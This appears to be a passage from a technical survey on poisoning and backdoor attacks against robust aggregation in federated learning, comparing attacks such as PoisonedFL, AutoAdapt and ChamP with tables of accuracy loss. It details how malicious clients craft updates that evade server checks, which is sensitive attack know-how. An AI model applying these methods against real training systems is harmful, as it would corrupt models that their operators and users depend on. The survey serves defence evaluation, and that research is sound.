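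Against Krum, the attacker sends the update $-\lambda s$ and looks for a large $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects that update. Collusion makes this much easier. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to the nearest 78 others. The other 19 malicious clients send almost identical copies, so 19 of those distances are close to zero and the update has to be near only 59 honest ones. Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on $\lambda$, start there, and halve it until Krum selects the malicious update.

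Against trimmed mean, an attacker can provably do no better, by one measure, than to place all its values beyond the honest extreme on the harmful side. With 20 malicious clients and 20 values trimmed at each end, the server removes every malicious value and the 20 honest values at the opposite end, then averages the remaining 60, all of them honest. If the honest values follow a bell curve, that average is off by about 0.42 standard deviations. The same attack shifts the median by about 0.32 standard deviations. When honest clients disagree so much that their average step is smaller than the shift, the parameter moves the wrong way.

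An attacker that cannot see the honest updates estimates $s$ and the extremes by training its own clients honestly. In one test on handwritten digits with trimmed mean, where a fifth of the clients were malicious, the attacker got the direction right for 72% of the parameters with 50 clients in total and for 76% with 100.

The table gives the error rates of neural networks before and after the attack. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious, and data differed moderately between clients. The attacker knew the rule but saw only the data of the malicious clients.

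| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11% → 75% | 6% → 14% | 6% → 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% → 90% | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| CH-MNIST (colorectal tissue) | 29% → 73% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 57% |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (cell measurements) | 3% → 17% | 2% → 14% | 3% → 17% |

Fang and colleagues let the server know exactly how many clients were malicious, an advantage these defences would lack in practice. Flipping labels on the same 20 clients left Krum's error on the digits at 10%. Testing with label flipping alone would therefore have made Krum look safe on a task where a tailored attack made three quarters of its answers wrong.

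### Tailoring the direction as well

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr improved both parts of this method. Halving stops at the first size that survives the defence, which may be little more than half the largest size that would survive. In the five-client example, it would stop at 1.30 and miss 1.43. Their search increases the size after a success and decreases it after a failure, using smaller and smaller steps.

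The attacker also has three directions to choose from: the opposite of the honest average, the opposite of its signs, and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation across honest clients. The attacker tries all three in a small simulated federation and uses the most damaging. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the standard-deviation direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points and the other two by about 15. Against Krum on the digits, the opposite of the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the opposite of its signs lowered it by 24.1.

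The attacker's objective depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attacker wants the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum selects a malicious update. Against Multi-Krum, it wants the largest $\gamma$ at which all the malicious updates are selected, since each one can displace an honest update. Against trimmed mean and median, it maximises the distance directly.

Each cell in the next table gives two accuracy losses in percentage points, first from the attack of Fang and colleagues and then from that of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and the attacker again knew the rule but not the honest updates. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, FEMNIST contains characters from thousands of writers, and the CIFAR-10 model was AlexNet, an older image network.

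| Dataset and clients | Krum | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 19.8 / 43.1 | 11.2 / 35.3 | 12.9 / 45.0 | 12.6 / 39.1 |
| Purchase, 80 | 4.4 / 60.8 | 12.2 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 22.2 | −1.0 / 14.1 |
| MNIST, 100 | 17.4 / 24.1 | 10.6 / 15.6 | 1.7 / 10.6 | 1.5 / 4.1 |
| FEMNIST, 60 of 3,400 per round | 1.9 / 2.9 | 30.8 / 57.1 | 7.9 / 20.1 | 0.8 / 18.2 |

In the trimmed-mean column, the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 15.8 points when the attacker saw every honest update, while the newer attack lowered it by 45.8. This is puzzling because Fang and colleagues proved that their attack on this rule is the best possible with that knowledge. However, their proof concerns how far the model moves against its intended direction in one round, which is only a proxy for the accuracy lost over a whole training run. One likely reason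 for the gap is that the standard-deviation direction pushes every parameter the same way in every round, so its effects can build up, whereas the direction $s$ changes whenever the honest clients change theirs.

The damage an attack does also depends on how much the clients' data differ. In the table, only the FEMNIST clients had dissimilar data, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr separately tested MNIST and Purchase divided unevenly among the clients, using the scheme of Fang and colleagues. All the attacks did more damage as the clients' data became more different, and the newer attacks outperformed the older ones, especially where the data differed most. This increase in damage fits the arithmetic above, in which the damage to trimmed mean and median grows with the spread of the honest updates.

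Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the server computes the global model with and without each update, compares the two on a small validation set, and discards the updates that do the most harm. Combined with trimmed mean, it reduced the error of a simple digit classifier under attack from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated this defence by sending extremely large malicious updates. Trimmed mean removes these when the server computes each model, so leaving out any one of them barely changes the model. They therefore score about the same as honest updates, and some are not discarded. The attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all four datasets.

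This argument holds only if the server averages the updates it keeps. Fang and colleagues instead describe applying the robust rule again to those updates, which would trim a few enormous values, so the collapse may apply to a weaker version of their defence. Their own test was also incomplete because it used attacks tailored to trimmed mean and Krum but none tailored to the validation step.

### Backdoors and the weighted loss

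An attacker that wants a backdoor cannot just push the model away from the honest average, because the model has to stay accurate. It has to train an update that works and also looks normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put both aims into the loss function that the malicious client minimises:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{evade}} .$$

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an attack called constrain-and-scale, in which a malicious client trains its model with a two-term loss function. The first term covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, since the client trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The second measures whatever the server checks, such as the distance between the client's model and the global one. The paper cites Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows this check. After training, the client scales the update up so that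 it survives averaging. The paper reports that the attack evades detectors based on the angle between a client's model and the global model.

The attacker fixes $\alpha$ in advance, which makes the attack a weak test of a defence. Suppose a backdoor has strength $x$, the attacker wants a strength of 3, and the server rejects anything above 0.2. With squared distances for both aims, the attacker minimises $\alpha(x-3)^2 + (1-\alpha)x^2$, which gives $x = 3\alpha$. A tester who tries $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9$ gets strengths from 0.3 to 2.7. The server rejects all nine, so the tester concludes that the defence works. A backdoor of strength 0.2 would have passed, but the tester would have needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.067 to find it.

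Even when a value of $\alpha$ succeeds, the attack is usually weaker than the server would allow. If the server's limit were 1, the best of the nine values would give $x = 0.9$, because the evasion term keeps pulling $x$ towards zero even after it is small enough for the server to accept. When $\alpha$ is very small, the evasion term dominates and small changes in it destabilise the training.

The problem gets worse when a defence uses several checks. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) gives the example of a main loss of 10 and two evasion losses of 1 and 0.0001. Training barely reduces the last one because it already appears minimal, but the server may measure that quantity on a fine scale and reject the update because of it.

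### Writing the checks as constraints

Krauß and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with constraints in AutoAdapt. To pass a server's filter, an update's distance only has to fall within the range that honest clients produce, not be as small as possible. The attacker finds that range by training honest models on its own clients, then constrains the poisoned model to stay between the lowest and highest values. This gives two inequalities per check, each of the form $h_j(x) \le 0$, where $x$ now stands for all the model's parameters.

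To train under these constraints, they use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. The malicious client minimises

$$f(x) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j \Bigl( \max\bigl(0,\ \mu_j + \rho\, h_j(x)\bigr)^2 - \mu_j^2 \Bigr),$$

where $f$ is the main loss, $\rho$ is a fixed penalty strength and $\mu_j$ is a weight for constraint $j$. After each step, a violated constraint has its weight increased by $\rho\,h_j(x)$, while a satisfied one has its weight reset to zero and stops affecting the training. The weights therefore take over the job of $\alpha$, separately for each check, and adjust themselves.

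In the example with a limit of 0.2, if $f = (x-3)^2$, $h = x - 0.2$, $\rho = 10$ and $\mu$ starts at 0, the successive solutions for $x$ are 0.67, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.20. The method finds the strongest backdoor that the server would accept, without anyone having to guess how to balance the backdoor's strength against the limit.

Krauß and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and a backdoor that labels green cars as birds. Each malicious client trained for ten passes over its data and applied the constraints from the eighth pass. When the server checked only the angle between models, the client met the constraints within seven batches. The hardest test checked both angle and distance in each of seven layers, for a total of 28 inequalities. AutoAdapt met 26 and missed two by a negligible amount, and the backdoor still worked in the global model. The weighted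 loss satisfied one or two checks on the whole model, but whenever the server checked every layer, at least one layer fell outside the honest range.

They also bypassed four working defences:

- **Clustering by angle:** the server groups similar models and discards outliers. It discarded one honest model and kept all the poisoned ones.
- **FoolsGold:** this defence compares the last layers of clients' updates. Matching the last layer to the honest range was enough to get past it.
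- **Krum and Multi-Krum:** both selected only poisoned models, so the backdoor worked every time.

The results for Krum are weaker evidence than they seem, because its guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$ for $f$ malicious clients out of $n$. With nine malicious clients out of 20, both sides equal 20, so the guarantee did not apply. The attacker could also estimate the range of honest updates from nine clients whose data resembled everyone else's, which is more information than most attackers would have.

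Krauß and colleagues report that AutoAdapt makes testing about fifteen times faster. Nine training runs with different values of $\alpha$ took 229 seconds, while one AutoAdapt run took 14.6 seconds when it applied the constraints only in the last pass. Applying them in the last three passes took 20.5 seconds, which is still eleven times faster than the nine runs. A single run with one value of $\alpha$ took 25.5 seconds, so most of the gain comes from not having to repeat the run nine times. That saving still matters because researchers may otherwise try only one value.

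The method needs a loss function for every check, and Krauß and colleagues concede that writing one can be very hard. The older test is still used. *FAROS* (2026), a backdoor defence, models a sophisticated attacker as one that balances effect against stealth with a single $\alpha$, though the defence is meant to cover the whole range of $\alpha$ values. The attack in *Stealth by Conformity* instead adjusts this balance during training, using feedback from the aggregation.

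### Attacks on newer rules

Defenders responded to the attacks of 2020 and 2021 with new rules, and attackers then designed attacks against those rules. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) targets several of them, including FLAME, which clips every update to the median length, groups updates by direction, and averages only the majority group. The attacker first shortens its backdoored update to pass the clipping. It then rotates the update towards the honest average until its angle to any honest update is no larger than the widest angle between two honest updates.

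A backdoor attack designed against the FLAME defence worked on 74% to 82% of the targeted inputs across three image datasets, when 5% of clients were malicious and the attacker had no access to the honest updates. An existing attack that spreads the trigger over several clients, and was not adjusted for FLAME, worked on 1% to 19%.

Another target, MDAM, resisted its tailored attack better. Its clients send running averages of their gradients, and the server keeps the $n - f$ that lie closest together. On Fashion-MNIST with up to 10% malicious clients, the tailored backdoor almost never worked, even when the attacker saw the honest updates. With 20% malicious clients, it worked 68% of the time without that knowledge and 99% with it. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, it worked 46% of the time without that knowledge and 67% with it. The protection thus depended on the task and the share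 of malicious clients, which a test on Fashion-MNIST at 10% alone would not have shown.

Yang and colleagues also attacked centred clipping, which limits the length of each update. With a limit of 10, an attacker controlling 10% of the 50 clients reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 66% to 14%. With a limit of 0.1, an attacker controlling 20% of clients reduced Fashion-MNIST accuracy only from 81% to 79%. But the lower limit also kept the CIFAR-10 model from learning much. Even with no attacker, it reached only 12% accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%.

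Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, generalised the strategy of submitting updates near the edge of what the server accepts. They classify defences by the boundary between acceptable and suspicious updates. A hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum's, excludes every update outside it. A semi-soft boundary reduces the weight of updates with suspicious features, and a soft boundary reduces weight smoothly as updates become more suspicious. The attacker picks a starting update near the relevant boundary, using the previous round's global update as the centre, and then shifts its direction or flips some of its signs. Each round does little damage, but it shifts the global update that serves as the centre for the next round.

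Zhao and colleagues tested this attack against 13 aggregation rules with 1,000 clients, or 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST. The server sampled 10% of the clients each round. On CIFAR-10, the error reached 90%, the level of random guessing, under seven of the rules, including plain averaging, trimmed mean and FoolsGold. It was 18% under FLAME and 20% under RoseAgg, a defence against colluding clients. These figures include the model's ordinary error, which seems to be somewhat above 10%. Zhao and colleagues do not state what share of clients was malicious in these main results, so the figures rank the rules but do not show how many clients the attacker needed to control.

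### Several checks at once

One response to these attacks is for the server to check several measures that conflict, so that an attacker who improves one worsens another and has to choose between evading the checks and having an effect. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this the adversarial dilemma and built a defence on it, MESAS, which applies statistical tests to six measures in turn. They tested it against a stronger version of the weighted-loss attack, which first rescales all the evasion terms to the size of the largest loss and can also freeze some parameters or copy them from an honestly trained model. This attack got past nine earlier defences, but MESAS detected it consistently.

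Each check defines a set of acceptable updates, and an update must lie where these sets overlap to pass every check. Adding a check can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, so the worst possible attack gets weaker or stays the same. How much weaker depends on whether any effective backdoor lies within the range that honest updates cover, which can't be determined from the number of checks. AutoAdapt effectively satisfied 28 constraints at once with a working backdoor. The constraints were all distances and angles, though, which an attacker can improve together more easily than measures chosen to conflict.

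MESAS may therefore be stronger than the defences that AutoAdapt bypassed, but its published test doesn't establish this. The rescaling happens once, before training, and the attacker still balances everything with one fixed $\alpha$. A year later, Krauß and Dmitrienko themselves, with two co-authors, criticised this kind of test as inadequate, but they did not include MESAS among the four defences on which they tried AutoAdapt. They also counted a backdoor as a failure if it worked on 60% or fewer of triggered inputs.

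Adding checks also means rejecting more honest updates, even when there is no attack. If each of six tests wrongly rejects 2% of honest updates, and the errors are independent, the server loses about 11% of its honest updates in every round. Loosening the tests to avoid this also gives the attacker a wider range of updates that will pass. Krauß and Dmitrienko designed their tests to distinguish unusual data from poisoning, and they point out that data did not vary freely between clients in earlier evaluations.

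### What a failed attack establishes

A successful attack proves that the rule can let a damaging update through in that setting, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search did not find such an update. The search may have stopped too early, as when it tries only nine values of $\alpha$, or it may have had the wrong objective.

Several results show tailored attacks missing damage that was there to find. Bulyan is a rule that combines repeated Krum selection with a form of trimmed mean. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacker could not see the honest updates, its attack tailored to Bulyan cost the CIFAR-10 model 34.6 points, while one of their rule-agnostic attacks cost 41.1. An attacker that knows the rule is free to use the second attack, so the tailored search had not found the worst case. (Their introduction gives larger losses for this attacker, 45.6 and 44.5 points, but their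 results table lists those under an attacker that does see the honest updates.)

The attack by Yang and colleagues on centred clipping had a similar flaw. It kept each update just within the length limit, which reduced Fashion-MNIST accuracy to 47% with 20% malicious clients and a limit of 10. Sending far longer updates and letting the server clip them reduced accuracy to 9%. The shorter updates did less damage because they used part of their permitted length to resemble honest updates, which centred clipping does not check for.

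FLAME and RoseAgg show most clearly that testing a defence only with the newest attack can make it look much stronger than it is. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME had 18% error under the newest attack, the boundary attack, but 77% under FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that alters only a few selected parameters. RoseAgg's error was 20% under the boundary attack and 44% under ByzMean, an attack from 2022.

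A tailored attack says more about the worst case when a proof shows that no attack can do better. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) considers rules that reweight updates until their variance in every direction is below a threshold. The threshold has to exceed the variance of the honest updates, and the attacker uses up the difference. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates all sit at distance $z$ from the honest average, they shift the overall average by $\varepsilon z$ and add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2$ to the variance. With room for extra variance $v$, the largest shift is

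$$\varepsilon z = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\, v}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

which grows roughly with the square root of the malicious share when that share is small. The attack in that work reaches the theoretical upper limit on the shift, so a cleverer optimiser could not improve on it by more than a constant factor. The limit applies to the average in a single round, however, and the results for trimmed mean show how loosely that can relate to the accuracy a model loses over a whole training run.

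## Attacks that work without knowing the defence

Attackers can do damage even when the server hides its aggregation rule. Most robust rules limit the influence of updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker can avoid this by keeping its updates close to the honest ones, however the server measures distance. It can also push the model in one direction for hundreds of rounds, or check each new global model for signs that its last update was accepted. Instead of knowledge of the rule, these attackers need other resources, such as realistic data or regular access to new global models.

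### Guessing the rule

An attacker can design its attack for one aggregation rule and hope that the server uses it. Fang and colleagues tested this on a simple digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attacker saw only its own clients' data. The table gives the model's error rates.

| Attack | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
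| None | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Built for Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Built for trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

An attacker who guesses the wrong aggregation rule loses most of the attack's effect. The attack designed for Krum added 3 points to the error under trimmed mean, compared with 13 for the attack designed for trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean attack had no effect on Krum. It worked against the median, but Fang and colleagues use the same attack for both rules, so this hardly counts as transfer. These small effects largely resolve the earlier conflict with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who report no noticeable effect when the attacker doesn't know the rule.

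An attacker can still do damage by guessing which rule the server uses. If the attacker thinks the three rules are equally likely, always building the attack for Krum adds 21 points to the error on average, compared with 25 for an attacker that knows the rule and picks the better attack. Nearly all of the 21-point increase comes from the case where the server uses Krum. Against the other two rules, the Krum attack adds only 4 points on average.

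An attacker's wrong guess about the defence does not protect a server that has none. In another test by Fang and colleagues, with less training data, the attack designed for trimmed mean raised the error under plain averaging from 10% to 54%.

### Staying among the honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can lower a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and every malicious client sends $\mu + z\sigma$. The coefficient $z$ depends on the numbers of honest and malicious clients, but not on the server's aggregation rule.

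The attacker can choose $z$ so that its own clients and the honest clients with more extreme values form a majority. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that takes 31 of the 80 honest clients. If honest values follow a bell curve, 31 of the 80 lie more than 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, so $z = 0.29$. The median then falls exactly on the malicious value. An attack tailored to the median shifts it by 0.32 standard deviations, only slightly more than this attack achieves without knowing the defence. The gap is much larger against trimmed mean, where the same malicious values shift the result by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the tailored attack.

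Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced the fixed coefficient with a search. As in their tailored attack, the attacker sends $\Delta_m = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$. But instead of simulating the rule, it increases $\gamma$ until the update is about to leave the honest spread, which they define in two ways. With $i$ and $j$ running over the honest updates, the Min-Max attack requires

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert ,$$

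and the Min-Sum attack requires

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 .$$

The second condition, Min-Sum, lets the malicious update be as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to $h$ honest updates equals $h$ times the point's squared distance from their average, plus a constant. Min-Max often allows more. If two honest updates lie at distance 1 on either side of their average, a malicious update at right angles to the line between them can be 1.73 from the average under Min-Max but only 1 under Min-Sum.

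In the earlier example with honest values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, both attacks send 1.30. Trimmed mean then returns 1.13, the highest value any attacker could force. Multi-Krum returns 1.18, compared with 1.21 under the tailored attack. The honest average is 1.05, so an attacker who does not know the rule loses about a fifth of the shift against Multi-Krum and nothing against trimmed mean.

These attackers need honest updates, or enough realistic data to estimate them by training their own clients honestly. They also have to choose the direction $p$. An attacker that doesn't know the server's rule tries each direction against several published rules in a small simulated federation and keeps the one that does well against most of them. The attack therefore relies on the server using a rule similar to the published ones.

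### What the missing knowledge is worth

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attackers that know the aggregation rule with attackers that don't, under the same conditions. The next table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10 of 50 clients are malicious and all clients take part in every round. For attackers that don't know the rule, it shows the most damaging of Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The last rule, adaptive federated averaging (AFA), discards updates whose angle to a weighted average is unusual.

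| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows rule and honest updates | Knows rule only | Knows honest updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
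| AFA | 66.8% | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

An attacker that knows neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates removes more than half the model's accuracy under four of the six rules. For an attacker that cannot see the honest updates, knowing the rule adds about 25 points to the accuracy loss under AFA, 13 under Krum and 6 under trimmed mean, but nothing under the median. The one-point gap mentioned earlier is the Bulyan result for an attacker that sees every honest update. Differences of 3 or 4 points may be due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs and less informed attackers sometimes did slightly better.

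The table overstates how well an attacker would do without knowing the aggregation rule, because it reports the best of three attacks, chosen after the results were known. When the attacker had no access to honest updates, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 38.7 points against trimmed mean but only 13.7 against Krum, while Min-Sum reduced it by 27.9 and 30.2 points respectively. An attacker that doesn't know the rule has to choose one in advance, and the wrong choice makes its attack 11 to 17 points weaker.

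Knowing the rule helps an attacker most when the defence has an unusual weakness. The validation defence by Fang and colleagues fails against enormous updates, which an attacker trying to blend in would not send. On the Purchase dataset, the attack tailored to this defence lowered accuracy by 89 points. The best attack that did not depend on the rule lowered it by 19 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by 8.5 when it did not. Keeping the rule secret would have protected that server fairly well until somebody discovered or guessed the flaw.

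Seeing the honest updates helps an attacker more when clients' data differ greatly. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, the tailored attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30 points if the attacker saw the honest updates and by 3 if it didn't. When the attacker couldn't see the updates, Min-Sum did better than the tailored attack, lowering accuracy by 8 points without knowledge of the aggregation rule.

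### Pushing the same way every round

The attacks above choose the most damaging update separately in each round, and the effects of different rounds can cancel. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured this on handwritten digits with trimmed mean as the defence, by counting how many parameters a malicious client pushed in the opposite direction from the round before. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, the client reversed direction on about 10% of parameters in each of roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later it reversed direction on more than 40%, and the model recovered, even though the attacker saw every honest update.

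Their own attack, PoisonedFL, fixes the direction before training starts. The attacker draws a random vector $s$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$, and its clients always push each parameter the way $s$ prescribes. A model pushed far enough in a random direction ends up guessing, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the task. In round $t$ every malicious client sends

$$\Delta^t = \lambda^t \, (v^t \odot s),$$

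where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $v^t$ sets the relative sizes of the changes and $\lambda^t$ their overall size.

To make the sizes resemble those in an honest update, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and copies the relative sizes of what remains. It sets $\lambda^t$ to a multiple of the length of that last change, starting at eight. It also checks whether the server is accepting its updates by counting how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If the server had rejected everything, each parameter would match with probability one half, because $s$ is random. When the count is not significantly above chance at the 1% level, the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%, but never lets it fall below 0.5.

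In a model with a million parameters, the attacker needs only 50.12% of them to match, so this check can detect an influence far too weak to affect accuracy.

The attacker needs global models from successive rounds and fake clients that the server admits, but no data, honest updates or knowledge of the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%. The tailored attack is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's, in which the attacker knows the rule and sees every honest update.

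| Defence | No attack | Tailored attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 50.9% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 53.5% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 33.9% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 36.8% | 80.1% |

PoisonedFL did by far the most damage, although its attacker knew the least. An informed attacker could also use it, so a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker with a weak method may still fail against an uninformed attacker with a better one. PoisonedFL was not always the most damaging attack, however. On Purchase with trimmed mean, it produced 54% error, compared with 70% for the attack by Fang and colleagues. FLAME also limited its error on that dataset to 28%, up from 12%.

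Sixty fake clients, or 5% of the honest number, were enough to defeat every tested defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

A server operator who knows about PoisonedFL can look for clients whose updates never change sign. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, and it worked until the fake clients flipped about 8% of their signs at random in each round. A second detector looked for clients with nearly identical updates, and the attacker evaded it by adding noise. In both cases the attacker was responding to a known defence, but a cautious attacker could take both precautions from the start, since neither reduces the attack's damage much.

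An attacker can also use global models to make up for a lack of data. Xie and colleagues used the models from the first 40 rounds to reconstruct artificial training images, and a classifier trained on these images misclassified only 10% of real digits. When an attacker used the images to run Min-Max against trimmed mean, the error rose from 2.1% to 5.4%, almost as high as the 5.7% reached with access to every honest update. Against FLTrust, the error was 3.7% with the artificial images and 12.6% with every honest update.

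### Learning from the next global model

An attacker can use past global models to predict the next one. FMPA, an attack from *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), does this with exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that gives recent values more weight. The attacker retrains the predicted model to be inaccurate while changing it as little as possible, then shortens the resulting update so that it strays no further than the updates its own clients produce when trained honestly. The attacker needs the data held by its own clients, but does not need to know the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates.

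With 20% of clients malicious, FMPA lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under trimmed mean from 84% to about 36%. The attack by Fang and colleagues, which is tailored to trimmed mean, lowered it only to about 60%. The most effective defence was DnC, a rule by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest out along it. The model kept about 76% accuracy under DnC.

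Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker choose how much accuracy to remove. The attacker aimed for accuracy drops of 2.5%, 5% and 10% under each of nine aggregation rules, and came within one percentage point of the target in 22 of the 27 cases. A competitor might prefer this to wrecking the model, since small drops are hard to notice.

ChamP, the attack in *Stealth by Conformity*, uses feedback to plant a backdoor. In every round the malicious client trains six small reference models on its own data, three with the backdoor and three without. It uses their outputs to train a classifier that recognises backdoored models, and applies this to the new global model. The result is a score $v_t$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how far the last poisoned update got through. The client then minimises

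$$L = L_{\text{poison}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{near}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \text{average of recent } v_t ,$$

where $L_{\text{near}}$ measures distance from the previous global model. When the backdoor seems to be missing, $\alpha_t$ rises and the client concentrates on blending in. When the backdoor appears, $\alpha_t$ falls and the client poisons harder.

The classifier detects signs of the backdoor earlier than the client could by testing how often the trigger produces the intended output from the global model. That rate stays low until the backdoor nearly works.

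The experiments used ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The table shows how often a small white square made the CIFAR-10 model predict the attacker's class. $L_{\text{near}}$ can be measured with Huber loss, which depends on the size of the differences, or with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle.

| Aggregation rule | Ordinary backdoor | ChamP with Huber loss | ChamP with cosine similarity |
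|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| Multi-Krum | 1% | 83% | 2% |
| Bulyan | 1% | 82% | 4% |
| Median | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| FoolsGold | 47% | 34% | 48% |

Feedback does not fully replace knowledge of the defence. The main results in *Stealth by Conformity* use different distance measures for different defences, which an attacker could not do without knowing the defence. Using Huber loss throughout preserves most of the gain, but makes the attack on FoolsGold weaker than an ordinary backdoor. The ordinary backdoor also has no camouflage, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from camouflage.

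Model accuracy on clean images usually fell by less than 4 points, but it fell from 88% to 82% under Krum on Fashion-MNIST. ChamP gained least against rules that an ordinary backdoor already beat fairly often, such as FoolsGold. Against the median, it gained 11 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on Fashion-MNIST. The median may accept part of an update and reject the rest, which makes the feedback harder to interpret.

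### Identifying the rule itself

ChamP's client learns whether its update was accepted, but not which aggregation rule the server uses. There seems to be little published work on identifying the rule from successive global models, although an attacker should be able to recognise some rules easily without sending a suspicious update. Krum adopts a single client's update, so whenever it picks the attacker's, the global model changes by exactly that update or a fixed multiple of it. With an odd number of clients, the median copies one client's value for each parameter, so the attacker would find its own values in scattered parameters.

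Plain averaging and trimmed mean leave no such signature. To tell them apart, the attacker could send a very large value for one unimportant parameter and see whether that parameter changes in the global model. This takes a round and exposes an obvious outlier to the server. Settings such as a clipping threshold would be even harder to infer, because the attacker sees the effect of its update only after the server has combined it with everyone else's.

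Secure aggregation does not prevent any of this, since the attacker reads the global model and not the other clients' updates.

### Coordination

Attackers that share information can make up for not seeing honest updates. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes Fed-ADR, an attack in which malicious clients first train normally and send the results to a central orchestrator. The orchestrator uses these to estimate what honest clients send, and draws a set of random candidates for each poisoned update. It then runs a copy of the server's defence on every candidate and chooses the one that gets the largest number of malicious clients accepted and the largest number of honest clients flagged.

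Shaaban and colleagues tested this against MUD-HoG, a defence that looks for suspicious patterns in each client's past updates. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 91% to 67% on handwritten digits and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. These figures apply only to an attacker who knows the defence, because the orchestrator has to simulate it. If it simulated the wrong defence, it would choose its candidates by the wrong score. *XFED*, by contrast, presents an attack in which the malicious clients don't collude.

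### When the server rarely selects the attacker

Most of these results come from attackers that take part often. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with the server selecting only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. For an attacker that knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates, the accuracy loss fell from 38.7 points to 6.5 under trimmed mean, and from 39.5 to 15.8 under the median. In many rounds the server selected few or no malicious clients, so honest clients could repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues also found that random selection weakened every attack they tested.

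Informed attackers also became less effective, but not always by as much. Under AFA, the attacker that knew only the aggregation rule still reduced accuracy by 36.7 points, while the one that did not know even the rule reduced it by 3.6. Infrequent selection can therefore make secrecy more valuable.

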